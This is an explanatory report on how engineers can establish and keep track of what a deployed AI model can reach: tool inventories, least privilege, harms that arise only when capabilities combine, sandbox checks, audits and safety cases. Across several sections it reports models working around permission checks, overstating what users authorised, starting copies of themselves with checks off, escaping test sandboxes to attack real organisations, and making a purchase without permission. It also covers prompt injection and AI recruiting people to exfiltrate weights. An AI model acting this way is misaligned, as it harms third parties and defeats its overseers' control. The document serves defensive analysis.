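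A model can also use more access than its user meant to give it. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few others, it started copies of itself with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean up to a thousand in ten million.

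Outsiders can exploit a model's access too. Someone without an account might hide instructions in a web page or an email for the assistant to read, a technique called *prompt injection*. This is misuse, because a person intends the harm, but the attacker relies on the assistant's access to the firm's mail. Removing the assistant's web access protects more against this attacker, who then has fewer places to hide instructions, than against a malicious user, who can still use a browser.

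A model without tools may still be able to act through the person it is talking to. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help copy its parameters out of the company. They expect developers to need safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in such cases. But the person doesn't have to be malicious. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers whether the model might plant a flaw in code and give engineers an innocent explanation for it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents coached whistleblowers. A whistleblower can call a journalist even if the model has no connection to the outside world.

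In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a user's affordances are within a model's reach if the model can persuade the user to use them on its behalf. To claim that a chatbot without web access cannot act on the outside world, one must therefore also assume that the model is bad at persuasion or that its users will refuse. If the model talks to many people, those refusals have to be very dependable. If one employee in a thousand would send a suspicious message at the assistant's request, and the assistant asked a thousand employees independently, the chance that at least one would send it is about 63%. Most of the others would have seen the request and could report it, so the firm's protection would depend partly on whether they did and how quickly someone responded.

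## How can anyone establish what a deployment lets a model do?

One overlooked connection is enough to defeat the claim that the office assistant has no way to send a false invoice. To support that claim, the engineers need an inventory of everything the assistant has, evidence that the running product matches the inventory, and an analysis of what else the assistant could use those things to obtain.

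### The inventory

The inventory has to cover network routes, credentials, data, memory and the people who act on the model's outputs, as well as the model's tools. For the office assistant, it might look like this.

| Part of the inventory | What the engineers would list | What they might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Document search, a calendar | The calendar can also send invitations to people outside the firm |
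| Network routes | The firm's document server | The document server has its own internet connection |
| Credentials | The assistant's account | Passwords that employees have saved in shared documents |
| Data | The shared folder | Outsiders can add text to it, for example by sending in a form |
| Memory | The current conversation | Files that one conversation leaves for the next |
| People | The employee who asks a question | A clerk who pays any invoice that appears in a certain folder |

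The engineers should record what each account allows, which may be more than the product normally does with it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that operate ordinary software, distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, the assistant might only ever choose "save draft", while its connector logs in with an account that can send mail from every mailbox in the firm.

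Some entries in a list of tools are so broad that they are almost useless. Chen and colleagues describe mouse and keyboard control as the most general kind of action, because it works on almost any visible interface. If an assistant controls an employee's screen, "mouse and keyboard" is a complete list of its tools, but engineers still have to work out everything the employee can do while logged in.

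### A worked checklist

Stix and colleagues offer a checklist for deciding what to put in the inventory. They designed it to prevent people from losing control of AI systems, but most of the questions also apply to false invoices. They focus on deployment context, affordances and permissions because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or how strong those capabilities would have to be.

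Stix and colleagues start with the deployment context. An AI system that transliterates old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and could spread because of complexity or a lack of time to respond. They would reject some deployments regardless of the safeguards, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons.

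Their worked example is an AI system that summarises and answers a user's email. Its proposed affordances are a mail connection, read access to a calendar, the internet and the user's files. Its proposed permissions are to read, send and delete mail and to download attachments. They assume the inbox is not high-stakes, then ask whether the system needs each item and how to narrow it.

| Proposed access | What could go wrong | Narrower alternative |
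|---|---|---|
| Internet | It adds risk, and the user can supply the necessary information | No access |
| Deleting mail | The user may be unable to recover it | Archiving only |
| The user's files | The system could attach a confidential file | One folder that only the user can fill, or attachments added by hand |
| Sending mail | The message could contain something private | The user approves each message |
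| Reading mail | The system could reveal one correspondent's mail to another | The current thread only |
| Reading the calendar | The system could reveal private appointments | Free and busy times without details |
| Downloading attachments | The file could be malicious | No downloads, or only small files of less risky types |

These changes apply the principle of *least privilege*, which is to grant only the access that a task needs. The principle is well established in computer security, and it helps whatever the cause of the trouble. A system that can't delete mail won't delete it by mistake, on a dishonest employee's orders or because of instructions hidden in a message. Limiting access also shortens the inventory, so the engineers have less to check.

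Narrowing a model's access, like closing any channel, can also prevent useful work. An assistant that sees only the current thread can't remind the user what a customer agreed to last month. Stix and colleagues accept this, and expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader access as they improve. The access a task needs also depends on how the firm describes the task. Answering mail doesn't require the internet, but it might if the task includes telling customers where their parcels are. In that case, the firm could allow access to only the courier's website.

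Stix and colleagues don't claim that their example is exhaustive, and they explicitly leave out prompt injection, so the firm would have to add a question about who can write text that the assistant reads. They also consider whether the system should be able to ask the user for more access, and think that without such requests there is probably little risk of it manipulating the user into granting permissions. That seems right if only an administrator can change the settings. If any employee can change them, though, the assistant could ask for more access in an ordinary reply.

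The checklist still requires some measurement of ability. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues ask which behaviours it would unlock given the system's capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate people into giving it more. The engineers can't answer either question from the settings alone.

### Harm from combinations

Engineers who approve the inventory one item at a time can miss a harm that requires several items together. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of capabilities can each be safe alone but unsafe when combined.

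The proof uses a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which states that a system with certain capabilities also gains certain others. The *closure* of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains the capabilities in *A* and all those gained by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. Spera counts *A* as safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden capability.

Three capabilities are enough for a counterexample. Call them *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and suppose that the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*. Then:

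- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe

Suppose the staff of an office draw lots at Christmas, and each person secretly buys a present for a colleague. One file lists each employee's number, and another lists which number is buying for which. An assistant that can open only one of the files can't tell anyone who is buying their present, but an assistant that can open both can. An engineer who checked each file separately would correctly find that neither gives the secret away, and would still approve an assistant that could reveal it.

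The result depends on the rule requiring both files. If every rule required only one capability, combining two sets of capabilities would never make anything reachable that wasn't already reachable with one of them.

The remedy is to calculate the closure of everything the deployment has at once. Twenty tools have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, but engineers don't need to check each one, because Spera also shows that every subset of a safe set is safe. The calculation is quick even for long lists of rules. Spera gives the example of a travel-booking system that starts with only the ability to understand a request and look up the customer's profile. Eight rules then give it all twelve listed capabilities, including a discount offer that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance together.

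Engineers can work out the assistant's reachable capabilities in the same way. They start with the inventory, add whatever the assistant could obtain with it, and repeat until they find nothing more to add. For example, if the assistant can read a document that contains a password, they add the account that the password opens, and then everything that account can reach.

Spera's model treats a capability as permanent once a system has gained it, although a borrowed login may expire. It also assumes that a rule always works when its conditions are met, although a weak AI model might fail to match the numbers in the two files. Both assumptions make the calculation too pessimistic, which is the safer kind of error. But Spera's model also assumes that somebody knows all the rules. If nobody has noticed that the two files use the same numbers, the calculation will wrongly show that the assistant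 is safe. Spera leaves open how to learn such rules reliably from records of what systems do.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied for decades how people combine privileges. To find out how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections. About 43% included a step that needed more than one capability at once. These were ordinary requirements, so the figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous. It also depends on an automated rule for identifying these steps, and replication on two other collections is still pending. Spera works for a company with a provisional patent on the method, which is another reason to wait for the replication.

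### Checking the running system

An inventory may describe what somebody meant to build rather than what the firm is running. To check, the engineers can read the live settings, search the logs for connections that should not exist, and try the forbidden connections themselves. They should make these attempts from the assistant's own account and machine, because the network may block an engineer's laptop but let the assistant through.

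Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen without such checks. Anthropic and Irregular, which provides test environments for AI models, believed that some capture-the-flag exercises had no internet access. The test machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the companies. In July, Anthropic found from a review of 141,006 test runs that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

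The earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Trying to load a public web page from one of the machines might have been enough.

Only six of the runs Anthropic reviewed were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anyone who judged the isolation by its incident rate would have thought it excellent. But a model with no recorded incidents may have no route out, or it may have one and seldom have had a reason to use it.

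The mistake also affected how the models behaved. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, so for most of each run they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope, though they would still have had the connection.

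### Limits that a model can get round

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in sandboxes. It had tested their isolation and believed they were cut off from the internet, but they could reach it through a supporting service with previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's models used that service to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the activity, and they connected it to the attack the next day.

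Evidence about a deployment's limits is of little use if it doesn't reach the people relying on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

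Anthropic stresses that its own models got out through an open path, whereas OpenAI's had to exploit an unknown flaw. Trying to load a web page would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake. In OpenAI's sandbox, the same attempt could have failed as intended, and the engineers would have recorded that the limit worked despite the flaw.

If a model might be able to get around a limit, the claim that it lacks the opportunity to cause harm includes a claim that it can't get around that limit. OpenAI's engineers were relying on their models being unable to find the flaws. A sandbox that contains a weak model may not contain a stronger one, even with the same settings. The claim that a model can't escape therefore needs the same kind of evidence as any other inability claim, including a serious attempt to elicit the model's best performance at escaping.

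OpenAI plans to use its own models to test its isolation continuously against simulated attacks. The incident suggests that these tests need to be demanding. The agents behind the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and most of them were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A model with an easy task has little reason to look for a way out, so a test with only easy tasks might have found no problem with the sandbox.

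OpenAI had intended most of the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another in the supporting service and shared what they found. An analysis of what one agent could reach would therefore have underestimated what they could reach together. Spera's proof also covers this case if *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to two agents instead of two tools.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. That is reassuring about the product, but it is evidence about the models' propensity, not about the strength of the sandbox.

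OpenAI has since added network controls designed so that no single breach gives a model access to the internet. Such layers can help a great deal if they fail independently. Two barriers that each have a 5% chance of failing would then have a 1 in 400 chance of both failing. But barriers that depend on the same software may fail together, and a model that is good at finding flaws in one may be good at finding them in the other.

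### When the access is intentional

An accurate inventory of what a deployment lets a model do doesn't prevent harm if the deployment allows too much. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further incidents from two independent testing organisations, including the UK's AISI. AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI discovered this on investigation and contained the incident within about an hour.

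As is standard in its cyber tests, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. They exceeded the intended scope of the test, which was a limit on what they were permitted to do, in a loose sense of "permitted". The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the agents' network access, but he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with that access and no filters attacked real targets.

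The 10 runs are about 8% of the total, but that figure combines seven models and isn't the rate for any one of them. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The case does show that an engineer learns little from an inventory that just lists "internet access." That access lets an agent reach any website and, through those websites, many people. According to Scientific American, some agents contacted real people, and some left accounts and materials online that later agents could reuse. Erasing an agent's memory after each run would not have removed those accounts and materials.

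Least privilege would mean allowing only the sites that a test requires, but a tester may have a good reason to allow more, because a model that can look things up is closer to the one an attacker would use. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the danger. Testers who allow open access cannot argue that their agents lack the opportunity to reach outsiders. They have to rely on the agents' behaviour, or on somebody watching closely enough to stop the agents in time.

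### Checks by outsiders

A developer's engineers can inspect its settings, but its customers and most of the people its mistakes might harm can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using information the companies don't publish.

How much an audit establishes depends on how far the auditors have to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor who can log in as the office assistant and try its connections learns more than one who only reads its documentation, which records what the engineers believe about those connections.

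Brundage and colleagues also recommend that every finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and that it lapse automatically when these no longer hold. By this standard, a finding that an assistant cannot send mail would name the version of the assistant, the account and machine the auditor used, the ways of sending mail the auditor tried, and the date. It would also state who can change the settings, and whether the auditor considered what the assistant could obtain through other tools, other agents or the employees who use it.

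Auditors can reach wrong conclusions if they treat one component as the whole system, so Brundage and colleagues want them to look at an organisation's practices as a whole. Auditing one organisation may still be too narrow when several companies share the work. The mistake in Anthropic's tests came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and an auditor who examined only one company's records might have found nothing wrong.

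## Why do assurances based on limited access weaken as products change?

When an engineer confirms that the office assistant can't send mail, the finding applies only to the version and settings tested. Suppliers later add features, administrators switch them on, and employees reorganize their work around them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that such changes increase a system's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities. Rerunning the old tests on the model will therefore produce the same scores, even if the product now lets the model do much more.

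### How access grows around an unchanged model

An assurance based on limited access holds only while the assistant has no channel to the people it could harm, and new tools and connectors can create one. Somebody has to install a connector, so there is usually a record of it, but an administrator who turns it on at the sales team's request may not know that a safety argument depended on its absence.

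Once an assistant has persistent memory, an assurance can no longer assume that every conversation starts afresh. If a supplier's letter contains hidden instructions, an assistant without memory loses them when the conversation ends, but one with memory might act on them a week later. Memory can also combine facts from separate conversations. An administrator would probably notice when a memory feature was added, but not everything it later stored. The feature can also improve without anyone granting new access. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show ChatGPT's factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

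When an assistant runs unattended for longer, we can no longer assume that a person will see a harmful action in time to stop the next one. If the assistant sends an invoice every ten seconds, it sends 150 in 25 minutes and 270 in 45. This can happen without any change to the settings if users give it longer tasks and stop watching, though anyone who checked the logs would see it.

An assurance that somebody approves each action no longer holds once users grant wider permissions. The supplier can still truthfully say that the product asks first by default, and the firm may not know how many employees have clicked "always allow". Even where the prompts remain, they may protect little. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and that constant clicking leads people to stop paying close attention. Most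 of the accepted actions may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous ones users would let through.

An assistant can also gain influence because more people rely on it. Sharkey and colleagues include in a system's affordances the number of people it interacts with and how far others have built it into their own systems. Suppose one clerk checks every summary the assistant writes against the invoice, but a year later forty colleagues pay invoices based on the summaries alone. The premise that a person checks the output is no longer true, even though the assistant's tools and permissions are the same. The firm is least likely to notice this change, because it occurs in people's habits and doesn't show in the settings.

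### Reviewing tools one at a time

A firm that reviews each new tool separately does not examine any pairs of tools. A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 tools make 10 pairs and 20 tools make 190. Adding a twenty-first tool creates 20 more.

Spera's closure calculation avoids checking every combination only if somebody already knows which ones are dangerous. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such combinations by experiment. They kept one model fixed and updated the agent's memory, its prompts and skills, and its tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to the people who may use the stored bank accounts, and another adds an account to the agent's memory.

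Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a pair of updates only if the agent was safe with neither and with each alone, and if each update left it as useful as before.

| Set of tests | Pairs of updates safe when tested alone | Pairs unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) |
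| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together although every pair within them was safe. Nobody had designed the updates as attacks, and a reviewer who tested each one alone would have approved them all. The rates come from a single model and differ too much between benchmarks to predict what would happen in an office.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, an agent with ten items in each of the three components has 1,300 possible combinations across components, and one new item adds 120. Testing may also miss an existing dangerous combination if no test uses all its parts at once.

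### ChatGPT from 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only exchange text with its user, and its information stopped in late 2021. A firm could truthfully have said that ChatGPT had no way to look anything up, run a program or contact anyone. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced tools for finding current information, running computations and using other companies' services (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023).

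OpenAI restricted ChatGPT's browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms or carry out transactions, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI launches web plugins for ChatGPT* reports that the code tool ran behind a firewall and that OpenAI acknowledged a web-connected ChatGPT might send fraudulent emails. The Decoder reported that OpenAI gave the plugins to a small group first, citing new security risks.

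The next day, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out an inconsistency. OpenAI had used a firewall to cut the code tool off from the internet so that code written by the model would have no direct effects on the world, but it had also partnered with Zapier, a service through which the model could carry out more than 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps. The firewall restricted the code tool, but it didn't show that ChatGPT couldn't act on the outside world.

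Later releases removed more limits. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Lot More Personal, But Not For Everyone* describes the launch of connectors for businesses, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) lists more recent changes for organisations. Each claim in the table became false only for customers who had the relevant feature.

| Date | Change | Claim that stopped being true |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Browsing | ChatGPT cannot look anything up |
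| March 2023 | Code tool and third-party plugins | ChatGPT can only produce text |
| April 2025 | Memory draws on past conversations as well as a list of saved facts | Only facts on the list carry over to later conversations |
| 2025 | Connectors to Gmail, Outlook, Teams and cloud storage | ChatGPT sees only the company documents that an employee gives it |
| 22 May 2026 | General release of workspace agents, which can "own entire workflows on their own" | An employee directs each step of the work |
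| 19 June 2026 | The Slack connector can upload files and join channels | ChatGPT can search Slack but not act in it |

The limit on transactions didn't last either. Stix and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before making a purchase. Anyone still relying on the 2023 description of the browsing plugin would have thought a purchase was impossible.

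OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's models during these years, so claims about what the product was unable to do needed new evidence too. The Slack change shows the effect of access more clearly, because an administrator makes it by turning on a setting.

Some releases gave customers more control. Builders of the workspace agents could set limits on each app. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI let administrators choose when ChatGPT must ask before using a connected app. By default, ChatGPT reads from apps without asking and asks only before important actions, such as ones that are hard to undo. A firm that wants an employee to approve every use has to change that setting.

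Customers may have to reassess access even if they want everything to stay the same. On 16 October, OpenAI retired the connectors that administrators used to synchronise documents, and directed customers to apps that read Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams in real time. On 29 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it doubled the usage included in some subscriptions for Codex, its coding product, and for a feature called Work. A usage allowance limits how much an agent can do, so the increase is relevant to safety, although few people would read a subscription notice that way.

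### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with customers' software that uses its models. For Claude Code, it measured the length of *turns*, which run from when Claude starts work until it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds and changed little. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

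The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause and suggests users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. If so, opportunity grew partly because people changed how they used abilities the models already had.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and the rate rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Suppose a firm assumed that employees would stop 90% of harmful messages by checking each one. If employees skip the check in 40% of sessions and nothing replaces it, they will stop only 54%.

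The comparison doesn't prove that individuals became more trusting. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they supervise differently. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users were watching the work, but not that they would recognise a harmful action. When Claude stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to request missing credentials or access, and a user who grants such a request widens the agent's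 access mid-task.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool uses by customers' agents. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Claude classified these actions itself, and Anthropic found that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic couldn't connect separate requests into sessions or reliably distinguish real work from tests. The data also come from one company's models, and nearly half of the sampled tool uses were for software engineering, where people can check results more easily than in law or medicine.

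### How inability claims age

An inability claim can become false even if the firm's product stays the same, because somebody may find a better prompt, publish a better harness or fine-tune the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite a training method that drastically improved a model's performance on later tasks, using between 0.1% and 1% of the compute used in its original training.

The firm therefore has to look in different places for signs that each claim is failing. Its own settings will show a new connector, which could give the model new opportunities, but not a better harness on an outsider's computer, which could give it new abilities. However, products gain features every few weeks, and the people who switch them on often have no responsibility for safety.

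In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Phuong and colleagues' safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was based on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers worried that Google DeepMind would be working to add many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because those abilities also make products useful. They recommended that developers justify how long a safety case remains valid and say what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

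The reviewers also found that the inability argument depended on access. Phuong and colleagues assumed that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people had access to a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed. These cases suggest that a developer could undermine the argument by letting the same unstealthy model release software updates, though they don't show how often a harmful change would get through.

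### Auditing each expansion

Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every proposed change that expands a system's affordances, including new plugins, weaker guardrails and wider distribution. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. Developers would release a system in stages and move to the next stage only if doing so seemed safe.

An audit before the change lets the firm decline a connector before anyone depends on it. Such audits would have covered the 2023 plugins and the Slack connector's new actions. They would probably miss a clerk who stops reading invoices or an employee who clicks "always allow", because nobody submits these changes for review. Memory is also difficult to audit, since, as Sharkey and colleagues note, auditors can check a fixed store of documents once but have to keep checking one that grows during use.

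Auditing everything equally would also be slow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, warns that "a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure". It proposes analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change, then running targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for major ones. But someone has to recognise which changes are major, and each update in Zhang and colleagues' dangerous pairs had passed a test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration to be deployed, including memory, tool policies and workflows. This should catch more of the dangerous pairs than testing the new part alone, if the tests use both parts together.

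Apollo Research accepts in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that audits may create false confidence and that developers may learn to satisfy the audit without becoming safer. It also thinks auditors need regulatory authority behind their recommendations. Apollo offers audits itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but these are real limits on what its own work can achieve.

### Safety cases that follow the product

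A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that its owners keep updating with evidence from the running system. Denney and colleagues first presented the idea, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). In one version, engineers start with an estimated probability of failure, revise it as they count events in operation, and use the new figure in the rest of the argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes how engineers of automated vehicles choose safety indicators and treat a breach as a sign that the argument may need updating.

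Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose linking safety claims about AI to live measurements. For the office assistant, the firm could track how many accounts can send mail, how many messages leave the firm, how often employees approve actions automatically, and how long the assistant works unattended. These figures can show that a premise has failed before anyone is harmed, but the firm has no comparable log of how carefully a clerk reads the assistant's summaries.

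The measurements may be hard to turn into a level of risk. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, notes that monitors typically report only whether a system has broken a constraint, not the probability that it will fail. Frequent releases make that probability hard to estimate. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 independent conversations a week without incident. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on its incident rate is about 0.3% after one week and 0.03% after ten. But if a relevant change arrives every week and the engineers cannot assume that earlier results still apply, they have to restart the count each time, and the limit never falls below about 0.3%.

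Someone also has to act on the measurements. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer whose red team keeps attacking the safeguards after release. The developer commits to repairing the safeguards, or in an extreme case restricting access, before the estimated risk passes a set threshold.

### Expiry dates

Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. An expiry date is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. When the assurance expires, the firm can ask the clerks how they use the summaries, which a software update wouldn't have prompted it to do.

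But expiry dates are slow to catch changes. If changes come at random times, an annual review finds them after six months on average, and a quarterly review after about six weeks. The ChatGPT changes of 22 May, 8 June and 19 June 2026 all fell within four weeks. The firm needs to check connectors and permissions each time they change, with the expiry date as a backstop.

### Why restrict access anyway?

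Limits on access are still among the quickest safeguards to apply. A company can remove a permission without first determining which capabilities are dangerous, which is why Stix and colleagues recommend starting there. A company that hosts the model itself can switch off a connector for every customer, whereas retraining the model would take longer and require new tests. The company can lift the restriction if it proves unnecessary.

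The setting is easier to reverse than its effects. Switching off the mail connector doesn't recall invoices already sent, and the assistant may retain what it has already read. Removing access also gets harder as people come to rely on the feature. A week after the connector is introduced, employees can easily return to sending invoices by hand, but after two years the firm may no longer have enough staff to do so.

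Stix and colleagues concede that society may not always want restrictions that make AI systems less useful. They expect limits on access to help now and in the near future, but think these limits may fail later, partly because more capable systems may be better at persuading people to grant access or at getting around the limits. A firm that keeps its assistant's mail connector off gives up more when the assistant writes excellent invoices than when it gets the amounts wrong. The firm will therefore be most tempted to turn the connector on when it can no longer rely on the assistant's poor writing as a safeguard.

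## Who controls a model's access once other companies build on it?

A *model provider* such as OpenAI trains the model behind the firm's office assistant and usually runs it. Another company, the *downstream provider* (the supplier in the earlier examples), may have built the assistant on that model. The firm deploys the assistant, and its employees use it. Any of these parties can widen the model's access, but none can see all the access it has.

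### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types "Remind everyone who owes us money." The supplier's software adds standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends everything to the model provider through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one company's software make requests of another's. The model outputs a request to look up unpaid invoices. The supplier's software does the lookup and returns the results, and the model outputs a request to send six emails. If the firm requires approval, the employee clicks a button to approve them. The supplier's software then passes the emails to the firm's mail server.

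| Party | What it chooses | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which models to offer, to whom and on what terms | The text that passes through its API | The accounts behind the tools, and what happens to the output |
| Supplier | The built-in tools and the default permissions | The model's requests to use tools, and the results | How the model was trained, and how the firm's staff use its work |
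| Firm | Which connectors to switch on, which accounts they use and who must approve | Its own settings and mail logs | The supplier's full instructions to the model |
| Employee | What to ask for and what to approve | The answer and any requests for approval | Most of the settings |

Some companies fill several of these roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with Breeze, from the business software company HubSpot. OpenAI controls both ChatGPT Agent's model and its harness, and can see how people deploy it. HubSpot's customers use templates to build their own agents on OpenAI's models, so HubSpot may see only part of what those agents do.

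### What the model provider sees

In an API request, each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of details for the model to fill in. The supplier might name a tool "send_message", describe it as "Sends a message to a customer" and list an address and some text as the details. To use the tool, the model writes its name and fills in those details. The supplier's software normally sends the message, and the model provider receives only what that software returns, which might be just the word "sent".

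The model provider can read a false invoice, notice that the same customer account has requested hundreds, and block the next one. But the text it sees could be identical whether "send_message" is connected to the live mail server or to a test folder, and whether it logs in with the assistant's own account or the finance director's. The text also may not show whether a clerk checked the message first, or whether anyone paid the invoice. When Anthropic studied its customers' agents, for example, it couldn't reliably tell real work from tests.

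The supplier's description of a tool may also be wrong. If a tool described as "Saves a draft" actually sends the draft, neither the model nor its provider can tell from the text. A model that would never send an unapproved invoice with accurately described tools could then send one. Evidence that a model behaves well with its tools therefore applies only if the descriptions are accurate.

A model provider sees more when it runs a tool itself, as it may with web search or code execution, but it still may not know what the customer does with the results.

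### Connectors that anyone can write

Suppliers once had to write a separate connector for each service. With ten assistants and twenty services, that could mean 200 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, reduces this to thirty pieces of software, one for each assistant and one, called an MCP *server*, for each service. Khoo and colleagues explain that these servers give models a consistent way to discover and use tools. When an assistant connects, the server sends it a list of tools with their descriptions, which the assistant passes to the model.

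A supplier that supports MCP no longer decides which tools its product has. The firm, or an employee if the settings allow it, can attach a server that a stranger wrote after the supplier finished testing. One server may also permit very different actions. Khoo and colleagues give the example of the server for GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. That server lets an agent read proposed changes and also commit new code.

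The owner of a server can change its tools later, and MCP includes a message that notifies connected software of the change. A firm that approved a server in March might find that it offers more tools in June, even though neither the firm nor its supplier has changed a setting.

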